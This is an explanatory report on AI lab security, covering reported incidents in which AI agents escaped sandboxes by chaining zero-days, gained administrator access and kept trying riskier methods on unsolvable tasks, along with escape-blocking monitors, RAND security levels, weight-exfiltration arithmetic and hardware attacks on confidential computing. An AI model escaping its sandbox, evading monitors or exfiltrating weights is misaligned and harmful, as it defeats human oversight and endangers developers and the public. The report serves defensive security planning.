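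Anthropic's new classifier blocks an attempt to escape before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. This leaves an attacker no half-hour to work in, but every false alarm ruins a test. Anthropic paused its outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. Partners that test models with reduced safeguards now have to follow these rules:

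- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and check the configuration before each evaluation.
- Keep the keys to the model's interface outside the sandbox.
- Have the model look for ways out under close supervision before the real test, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- Give the model explicit limits, phrased as instructions, and stop any run that breaks them.

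The fourth rule takes little effort to follow, and evidence from OpenAI supports it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 percent) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. Removing every task that no model has solved would make the test less useful for measuring new abilities, so a developer also needs to reward agents for stopping. Anthropic has since added a task with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks.

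Much of Anthropic's other security work began in April, before the incidents came to light. The company reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights and customer data, blocked all outgoing traffic from its clusters by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and most work on new features stopped. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic acknowledges that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

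Neither company has published a total cost, but some parts can be estimated:

- **Monitoring:** OpenAI puts it at about 20 percent of the computing used to run the monitored models. For every $10 million of that computing, monitoring costs $2 million.
- **Investigation:** Outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing alone, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports.
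- **Idle processors:** If a two-week pause left 10,000 processors unused at $2 an hour each, it would cost $6.7 million. OpenAI continued other research, so it probably put many of its machines to use.
- **Staff:** If 150 engineers spent three months on security, that would be 37.5 years of work, or $15 million at an assumed $400,000 a year each.

These sums are modest for companies of this size. The delay to research probably costs more, because competitors may move ahead, but nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate how much.

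### Ordinary mistakes and automated attackers

SANS Internet Storm Center argues that the techniques in the Hugging Face attack were ordinary and only the autonomy was new. Much of the evidence supports this. The worker held secrets it did not need, a shared account had too many rights, and alerts went unanswered over a weekend. Elastic says its existing rules cover the types of behaviour involved, although it sells detection software and so has an interest in saying this. Anthropic's cases fit the argument even better, because an open internet connection and weak passwords are basic failures.

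SANS also advised treating OpenAI's first account as marketing until someone corroborated it. Hugging Face has since published a reconstruction from its own records and the agents' logs, and the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research have examined the models' behaviour, so the basic facts no longer depend on OpenAI's account.

The first argument for new defences is that attackers can use zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining zero-days. They also exploited zero-days at Hugging Face. Good configuration would have limited the damage, but it might not have prevented the first break-in at either company.

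The other difference is persistence. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, which would have discouraged many human attackers. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a weakness, and attempts are independent, 100 attempts succeed about 10 percent of the time and 5,000 succeed more than 99 percent of the time. A mistake that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in a weekend. Hugging Face wrote in its report, as quoted by noze, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

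The older measures therefore deserve most of the money, but companies have to apply them more thoroughly and respond much faster. A company that has not separated its clusters or limited what its credentials can access would gain little from an elaborate AI monitor. The newer defences matter most to companies that run powerful agents, because only those companies can read a model's reasoning and stop it before it acts. Hugging Face, by contrast, could see only the traffic reaching its own systems. Reading a model's reasoning is still an imperfect check, since what the model writes does not always match what drives its behaviour.

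## Deciding which attackers the model weights must withstand

Isolation, patching and monitoring cost money and slow people down, so a developer has to decide how capable a thief its weights must withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, provides the usual terms for that decision.

### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security; six government security specialists; six experts from the security industry; four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies; and two specialists in insider threats. RAND used these interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. It included a vector if there was evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented expected it to become practical,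 or if several experts reported cases that never became public.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has patched |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in how it checks identity |
| Going around the access control system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
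| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a vendor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, or placing a spy as a job candidate |

The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector in a single operation against a company with only basic defences. RAND generally put a defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it stops. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for state attackers, so only the top two levels need defences against those vectors.

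The scores are informed opinion. Experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers, but much less about spies, physical intrusion and the strongest states. Government specialists told RAND that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public, so a scale that relies partly on known cases may underestimate what states can do.

### What each level should stop

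*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research methods, uses RAND's 2024 definitions unchanged. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for one operation. Each level should also stop everything the lower levels stop.

| Level | The attacker's resources | What the level should stop |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
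| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Most lone professional hackers, and skilled groups that are not trying hard |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, or an insider with less skill but real access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million and a state's help | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies |
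| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with secret methods, several years, $1 billion and access built up over decades | Most of the few operations that the strongest states care about most |

RAND says that systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that "likely" has no probability attached. A developer therefore can't use a level to work out its chance of losing the weights in a given year.

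The levels also cover only theft, so a laboratory could meet SL4 and still train on poisoned data. Strong protection in one place doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief who finds a forgotten backup can steal the weights without attacking the main store.

### A small model tuned on customer records

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a free model with 8 billion weights on the claims of 200,000 customers, so that the model can draft replies to them. The figures that follow are assumptions.

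An attack is profitable when p × V > C, where p is its chance of success, V is what the thief gains and C is what the attack costs. Anyone can download the original model, so the tuned model's main value to a thief is the customer data they could extract from it. If the model has memorised details of 2 percent of the customers, and criminals pay $10 for each record, V is 4,000 × $10, or $40,000. A lone professional spending $10,000 would break even with a 25 percent chance of success, but a gang spending $1 million would lose money even if it were certain to succeed.

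The insurer would lose more than the thief would gain. Notices, monitoring and claims would cost $200 per person, or $800,000 in total, before any fine. If moving from SL2 to SL3 cut the yearly chance of theft from 3 percent to 1 percent, it would save an average of $16,000 a year. That is far less than the salary of one security engineer, so SL2 is the sensible choice.

That choice leaves the insurer exposed to any interested state and to gangs that can spend much less than $1 million because they already have the tools. It also leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at SL2. The model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a memory stick. The insurer should therefore borrow one measure from SL3 and sharply reduce the number of employees who can copy the file. Removing names and policy numbers from the claims before training would help even more,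 because there would be less to steal. The claims database needs at least the same protection as the model, since a thief would rather have 200,000 records than 4,000.

### A model that could help with serious cyberattacks

Suppose a laboratory has a model that can break into well-defended networks. RAND cites a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, a model from 2023. If V for the laboratory's model is the same, a criminal gang spending $1 million breaks even at a 0.5 percent chance of success, and a state spending $10 million breaks even at 5 percent. A $1 billion operation would cost more than V, but a state that wants a military advantage may value the model at far more than it cost to train.

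Most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the laboratory. NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack that spread worldwide in 2017, cost its victims an estimated $10 billion or more. If theft of the model created a 5 percent chance of another attack on that scale, the expected harm would be $500 million. A laboratory that counts only its own losses will therefore choose too low a level of security.

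SL4 is the right target here. The thieves with the most to gain are states, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. SL3 is not meant to stop them, and SL5 is not yet available. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for two other dangerous abilities, developing new biological or chemical weapons and automating AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force that includes laboratory security staff, instead treats automated AI research as the main case for SL5, because rival states would have so much reason to steal or sabotage that research.

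At SL4, the laboratory remains exposed to a state that makes the theft a top priority, and to some routine state operations, since SL4 is meant to stop only most of these. It is also exposed while it builds the SL4 defences, which may take years. In the meantime, it can keep the weights at fewer sites and give access to fewer outside partners. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, proposes giving the strictest protection first to riskier models used inside the company, such as versions without safeguards, which a thief could misuse without having to remove refusals.

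The need for SL4 is also temporary. The NCSC's Peter Haigh estimates that models with published weights trail the frontier by four to six months. If so, a thief who steals this model in its fifth month gains only a few weeks' advantage. Protection therefore matters most when the model is new, including before its release.

### What is known about laboratories' levels

Company statements are cautious and hard to translate into RAND's terms. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced measures to protect the weights of Claude Opus 4 against non-state attackers, which is close to the aim of SL3. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attempts at theft, but can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the company has also adopted some measures similar to those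 in SL4. It allows only approved programs to run and limits outgoing data, but it enforces that limit through the network rather than through hardware, as SL4 requires.

The figures that people quote for the whole industry are expert estimates:

- **February 2024:** Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3 (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*).
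- **May 2025:** Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, judged that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some much lower.
- **Mid-2026:** *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at broadly SL3.

The estimates suggest slow progress, but only weakly, because they came from three people with different information, none of whom published a method. Thiergart leads the SL5 task force, which gives her a professional interest in the gap and unusually good access to the companies' security staff.

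No independent test of a laboratory's weight security against RAND's levels appears to be public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* checked what companies promise and found one policy that calls only for security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for several dangerous capabilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic risk report but did not test the company's defences against theft.

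Two incidents are some evidence against confidently rating AI companies at SL3. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a cluster on its research network. A disgruntled employee with similar skills might have done the same, and SL3 is supposed to stop such employees.

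### Whether a company can hold out against the strongest states

RAND's experts disagreed more about SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

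Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Their draft identifies several obstacles. Current AI processors don't fully protect the weights from the host machine, and their makers don't claim that the processors resist physical attack. Training across several sites may be impractical if the weights can leave a building only on encrypted disks. A private company may also not be able to vet staff well enough without government powers. New processors and buildings take years, so a laboratory that starts preparing only when it needs SL5 will be too late.

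RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* makes a more optimistic case, that developers could already use proven technology to build very secure sites for running finished models. The sites would have fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted physical access, so they would be unsuitable for most general use. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little of that work into physical security to match.

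These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different activities. Running a finished model in a sealed building requires little contact with the outside, while a research laboratory needs new code, new data and hundreds of people running experiments. Protection against state-level attackers seems achievable within a few years for the finished model, but nobody has yet demonstrated it for a research laboratory.

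### Who should pay, and how much research slows down

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. For a company that spends $10 billion a year, that is about $3.3 billion. He said the estimate was not well calibrated, but no better public estimate seems to exist.

A company that spends this much alone falls behind competitors that don't. Anthropic gives this reason for recommending SL4 to the industry without committing to it unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped to build protections, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is convincing about incentives, but every laboratory can make it, and if they all do, none will reach SL4.

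Thiergart suggests that governments reward secure laboratories with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also calls for government help, but notes that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can finance much of the research themselves. Companies could reasonably pay for SL3, which protects their own property from ordinary criminals, and share the cost of anything higher with the public, which would suffer most of the harm. Public funding would need to be conditional on checks that the security is in place.

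The effect on research may be a greater burden than the price of the equipment. Some of RAND's experts insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called restricting access that much unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart thinks the strict separation of information usual in secret government programmes would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and research to be even greater for research methods, which people remember and mention in conversation. Anthropic built its prototypes partly to measure the loss of productivity, but its roadmap gives no figure.

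A hypothetical case shows why companies hesitate to adopt strict controls. If the controls slow research by a fifth, 12 months of work takes 15. A laboratory with a six-month lead would certainly lose half of it to avoid a theft that might erase all of it. On competitive grounds alone, the controls are worthwhile only if they prevent a theft that was at least 50 percent likely. Counting harm to the public would justify them at a lower probability, but the laboratory doesn't bear that harm.

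### Whether a scale built around human attackers still holds

RAND defined its attacker classes by people, time and money, and AI has changed what an attacker can do with a given budget. At the costs AISI recorded on Zero Energy, a lone attacker with the SL2 budget of $10,000 could now pay for dozens of attempts at a hardened network. The test had no defenders and no model safeguards, so it overstates what a customer could do today, but it is a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals all using Claude in cyber operations, so more than one class of attacker has access to this kind of help.

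Cheaper attacks also mean more of them, and RAND's scores describe a single operation. Defences that stop 99 percent of criminal operations have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once if ten gangs try in a year, and a 63 percent chance if 100 do. (Gangs that all use the same model would probably fail in the same places, which would lower these figures.)

RAND's most outdated assumption is that insiders have good access but much less skill than outside professionals. An employee with a capable model has both access and skill, and so does an AI agent that the company deploys. Thiergart and colleagues count misbehaving models as a form of insider threat, but their draft has no measures specific to such models yet.

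Other parts of the scale still hold. AI doesn't give a criminal legal cover, a tapped telephone network or an accomplice inside the building, and 12 of the 38 attack vectors involve physical access or human intelligence. The gap between gangs and states has narrowed much less for spying than for hacking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes describing attackers in more detail than a single scale allows. This would capture the difference, but companies and officials would lose a scale they can easily share.

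A developer can keep the five levels but stop relying on the budgets. Each time a much stronger model becomes available to attackers, the developer can recheck which of the 38 vectors a lone professional could now manage. For the hacking vectors, it would already be prudent to assume that an SL2 attacker has the skills RAND assigned to SL3 attackers. The insurer's decision would probably stay the same, because its model is still worth only $40,000 to a thief, but a laboratory that considers itself safe at SL3 has more reason to worry.

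## Keeping model weights from being copied

A developer that has chosen a security level must then protect one very large file that many machines need to read. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Because any single control can fail, RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Keeping the layers independent is the hard part, since one stolen administrator account may be able to disable several at once.

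### Keeping fewer copies

Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, a developer with 20 copies would have an 18 percent chance of losing at least one, compared with 4 percent for a developer with four. RAND therefore recommends keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops. From SL3 upwards, it also recommends keeping them in a few centrally managed places where employees can't make extra copies. At those levels, copying the weights to a new data centre requires approval from several people, including an executive such as the head of security.

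Training also produces copies of the weights. A run that saves them every six hours for 90 days leaves 360 copies, and the last few are worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. The developer can easily delete most of them, but it may need an early copy if it later finds poisoned documents in the training data.

The need to serve customers is the main limit on how few copies of the weights a developer can keep. A server with eight processors, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold one copy of a model with 1.05 trillion weights at one byte each, so 10,000 such processors could hold 1,250 copies. The developer can encrypt the stored file and keep the keys in a separate system, but ordinary servers have to decrypt the weights to use them.

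### Limiting who and what can read the weights

At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. Up to 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them with a limit on output. Nobody would have permanent access, and outside services would have no access.

Programs read the weights too, so counting only the people with access is not enough. A backup tool or a coding agent can read whatever its account permits, and the shared account at Hugging Face shows how easily such permissions grow. The engineers who maintain the access system are also a risk, since they could grant themselves permission. RAND therefore treats a change to that system's code as seriously as opening the weights.

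The main weakness of access lists is that an intruder who takes over an authorised person's session gains all of that person's rights. Shorter lists leave fewer sessions worth taking over, but they also show an attacker whom to target.

### Requiring a second person

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how such a rule works in practice. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve the request at that moment, and the permission expires automatically.

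Making access expire may matter as much as requiring approval for it. Fifty people with permanent access have a combined 438,000 hours of access a year. If each person instead requests two hours of access ten times a year, the total falls to 1,000 hours, and staff can examine every session.

The approver usually knows only what the requester wrote, and someone who approves dozens of routine requests will stop reading them. The two can also collude, or one intruder can steal both identities, as happened at LiteLLM. RAND warns in particular about ways around the rule, such as a command that forces a change through without review. Anthropic evidently still had some exceptions in 2025, when it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks.

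Code changes also need review, and there are many of them. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code and uses Claude to help review routine changes. This keeps engineers productive, but if Claude also wrote the change, it may miss the same problems in review that it missed while writing.

### Letting research code use the weights without reading them

Researchers need to experiment on a model, and the usual software gives them the whole file. RAND proposes three ways to avoid this.

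In the first approach, the security team certifies a small set of functions. For a customer-facing service, the function accepts text and returns text. For fine-tuning, one function accepts the numerical form of an input and returns the results of the model's final layer. Another accepts gradients for that layer (numbers showing how its results should change) and returns gradients for the input. Researchers can build a good deal with these two functions without seeing the weights.

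Certifying a function requires care, because one that looks harmless can leak all the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, a program that calls it a million times a second will copy all 1.05 trillion in about 12 days. A function that lets researchers define their own measure of error is just as dangerous, because an engineer can define the "error" as the value of a particular weight and read it from the output.

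RAND's second option lets researchers run any code on a server that returns very little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour. Alternatively, each approved researcher gets one gigabyte of output a month. That is plenty for charts and test scores but very little for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity. Suppose a model has 100 layers and passes 16,384 two-byte numbers from each layer to the next. Recording all of them takes 3.3 megabytes per token, so the monthly allowance covers about 300 tokens, or a page of text.

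The third option is a sealed room. Researchers inside can do anything with the weights, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring electronic devices in or out. People can carry away only what they remember or write down. The room suits work that needs the most flexibility, but it is expensive, hard to scale, and depends on searches that can find ever smaller devices.

RAND acknowledges that many current workflows, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability, satisfy none of the three options. A developer can start by moving routine jobs to the certified functions, so that fewer people need broader access.

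### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of the weights helps the defender. An intruder who controls the servers still has to move about a terabyte out of the building, and an egress limit can make that very slow. The time needed is:

T = f × S ÷ (n × c)

S is the size of the weights, f is the fraction the thief needs, n is the number of routes out, and c is the amount each route can carry per day. A model with 1.05 trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1.05 terabytes. Copying it out over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 23 hours. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 105 days.

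That figure understates the risk, because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, which halves the file here. Many large models are also built from "experts", sections that each handle part of the work. RAND thinks a quarter of such a model might be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The last column assumes that the thief finds five routes, each with its own cap.

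| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 GB a day | Five routes at 10 GB a day each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,050 GB | 23 hours | 105 days | 21 days |
| Four-bit version | 525 GB | 12 hours | 53 days | 11 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 131 GB | 2.9 hours | 13 days | 2.6 days |
| RAND's tenfold discount | 105 GB | 2.3 hours | 10.5 days | 2.1 days |

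Compression and extra routes together cut the time needed to steal the weights from 105 days to two. A single cap on all outgoing data, across every route, defends against the extra routes. With compression alone, a thief could still copy the weights in ten and a half days, so someone has to notice the theft within that time.

A developer can also set the cap according to how long the weights stay valuable. If freely available models catch up after about six months, a cap that stretches the theft over 180 days leaves the thief with little of value. For 105 gigabytes, that cap is 583 megabytes a day in total. RAND suggests a stricter limit of less than 1 percent of the weights' size a year, or 10.5 gigabytes for this model. Its example of monthly quotas doesn't meet that limit by itself. Fifty researchers with one gigabyte a month each could together take out 600 gigabytes in a year, so the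 quotas also need an overall cap.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to it. They probably disagreed partly because they had different machines in mind. A research server can work with very little output. A public service that writes 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 400 gigabytes of text, 40 times the cap in the example. The developer would have to exempt that traffic from the cap and check that it really is text, but a thief could still try to hide weights in it.

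SL4 requires hardware to enforce the network limit because an intruder with administrator rights can change a limit set in software. Neither hardware nor software limits on the network stop someone from carrying a disk out.

### Anthropic's limits since May 2025

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new security measures. Most of the others followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic described these controls as more specific to protecting weights. To build them, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also made it better at detecting intruders. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being noticed. It did not publish the rate, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Claude.

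Since then, Anthropic has tightened its controls but weakened its commitments. It now blocks outgoing traffic from its clusters by default and has built prototypes of the isolated networks that its 2025 report mentioned only as an eventual possibility. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable, but the 2026 version only recommends SL4 to the industry. Customers and regulators therefore have to judge the company more by what it has built, which is harder to check from outside than a written promise.

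### Encrypting weights while processors use them

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and on the network, and confidential computing also protects it while it is being used. The processor decrypts data only inside itself and encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data. For an AI model, the main processor, the AI processors and the connection between them all need this protection.

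The owner of the weights must also know that a distant machine really works this way before sending it the key. Hardware attestation provides the evidence:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the protected program starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The owner's key server sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the hash and its own firmware version.
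4. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the hash is on its list of approved software. The random number rules out an old report.
5. The server then sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. If an approved program has a flaw that leaks weights, the processor will still run it. An insider who can add a program to the approved list can defeat the scheme without tampering with the hardware.

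In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't yet ready for production. In autumn 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks that use physical access to a machine to target the connection between its processor and memory. For one of them, Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a $50 circuit board that sits under a memory module and redirects the processor to locations the attacker controls.

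WireTap and TEE.fail, from groups that included Georgia Tech and Purdue University, record the encrypted traffic instead. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could compare repeated patterns and recover keys that sign attestation reports. WireTap worked on DDR4 memory and TEE.fail on the newer DDR5, with equipment costing roughly $1,000. A thief with such a key can forge a report that an unprotected machine is secure, and the owner's server will then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The TEE.fail team showed that this also undermines attestation for Nvidia's protected AI processors.

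These attacks require someone to open a server. Confidential computing is therefore valuable against a remote intruder with administrator rights, but developers can't rely on it in buildings they don't trust. The key server can reduce the danger by accepting reports only from listed machines in guarded buildings, so that a key stolen from any other machine is useless. At SL3, RAND already asks for at least two locked or guarded entrances between the public and the servers.

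### Watching for insiders

Someone with permission to use the weights passes most of these checks. The remaining defence is to record what people do, compare it with their normal work, and plant decoy files that nobody has a reason to open. Because thieves are rare, most of the people flagged can be innocent. Suppose one of 2,000 employees is stealing data, and a monitoring system flags the thief with 80 percent probability in a given week and flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 20 innocent people that week, so a flagged employee has only about a 4 percent chance of being the thief. Investigators therefore need further evidence before they accuse anyone.

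Under its 2025 standard, Anthropic promises protection from some insiders, namely employees who have no access to systems that process weights. Employees who have access, or can request it, count as sophisticated insiders and are out of scope, although the two-person rule still applies to them. The policy containing this distinction took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated the new protections. Anthropic is open about the exclusion, but it leaves out the employees best placed to steal the model. Anthropic said at the time that it would keep improving its defences against them.

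In the best-known recent case, OpenAI staff found an audio recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. According to RTTNews' *Saudi Man Arrested For Installing 'sophisticated' Recording Device In OpenAI Office* (2026), people in that room often discussed proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments.

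Prosecutors charged the engineer, a Saudi national, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, but not with stealing weights. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The FBI alleges that he installed the device around 28 September and had a similar one in his bag. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) notes that the complaint doesn't explain what he meant to do with any recordings. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

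The complaint also describes warning signs. Security cameras allegedly recorded him near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September, though he had no authority to use it. For about a month he allegedly asked an AI productivity agent about meeting rooms and calendars. The Indian Express reports that, according to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Each question might look routine, and a company can find the pattern they form together only if it keeps and reviews the logs of its AI tools. OpenAI found the device quickly, about two days after it was allegedly installed, but the discovery was physical, and the room had no camera until afterwards.

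The arrest didn't surprise some former employees. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that staff had complained for years about how widely information was available. The company kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone with read access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have offered some protection, but an AI agent can now search it. Three people also said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes.

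OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of the models. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The sources are anonymous and partly describe the past, so their account can't establish how exposed the company is today. The security firm Hacktron AI supported part of that account, saying that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts and then reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. Nothing in either account contradicts OpenAI's statement about the weights.

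A case at Google shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former engineer there, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. According to the prosecutors' account in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, given when he was arrested in 2024, Ding copied material into a notes application, converted it to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to his own account over about a year. That is fewer than two files a day, too little to trigger an egress limit designed for a terabyte of weights.

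### Protecting know-how that leaves in conversation

Ding took research know-how, the same kind of information a microphone in a meeting room would pick up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call it algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. These may concern how to train a model, improve it afterwards, or run it more cheaply. Their July 2026 report extends RAND's five security levels to such knowledge.

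Ideas about model design are hard to protect because they can be conveyed in so little text. An hour of conversation contains about 9,000 words, or some 54 kilobytes of text, which would fit within even the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Some of the most valuable ideas take only a few sentences. Workshop participants told the RAND team that someone could give away an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an overheard phone call or at a party.

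Stolen weights and stolen know-how are useful to different thieves. Anyone who can run the weights can use them immediately, but they provide only one model, which becomes outdated. A training method can improve every later model if the thief has the processors, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a company whose methods were two years behind would need eight times the computing, so matching a $100 million training run would cost it $800 million. Some other ideas lose their value within weeks because somebody else discovers them.

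Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights, including six they added for this purpose. The six include drawing information out of people in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. Their experts rated several routes, including exposed passwords and former staff, as feasible even for amateurs. The ratings come from 20 participants, half of whom contributed remotely, so they are more useful for spotting neglected routes than for ranking routes.

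The main defence is to divide knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. At the third, the developer defines formal compartments, keeps a list of who belongs to each, and has its computer systems enforce the boundaries. At the fourth, it also encrypts each compartment separately. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the insights remotely, and some staff might live on site.

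If 200 researchers can each see everything, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18 percent. Dividing them into ten compartments of 20 leaves the expected number of leaks unchanged, but each leak now exposes only a tenth of the knowledge. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which the compartments prevent. An AI assistant with access to the whole codebase can also undo the separation by telling employees about work outside their compartment, so it needs the same access limits as the person using it.

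The experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states. The microphone at OpenAI is slight evidence for the second group's view, though a camera and a routine search of the room cost much less than shielding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which insights deserve protection. A developer could sensibly aim for SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its methods. The first two levels cost little and are worth adopting for any unpublished method that competitors would want.

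### What remains to protect after publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies. The developer can then lift its limits on access and outgoing data, at least for that model, which saves money and makes research easier. These limits still matter before release, because a leak would take away the developer's chance to finish its tests or decide not to publish.

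A developer can't take back published weights. If it later finds that the model helps with serious attacks, it can release a corrected version, but people will keep the old one. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that a model with published weights might never pass its tests for resistance to misuse, because users could probably remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The decision to publish therefore has to be based on what the model can do without safeguards.

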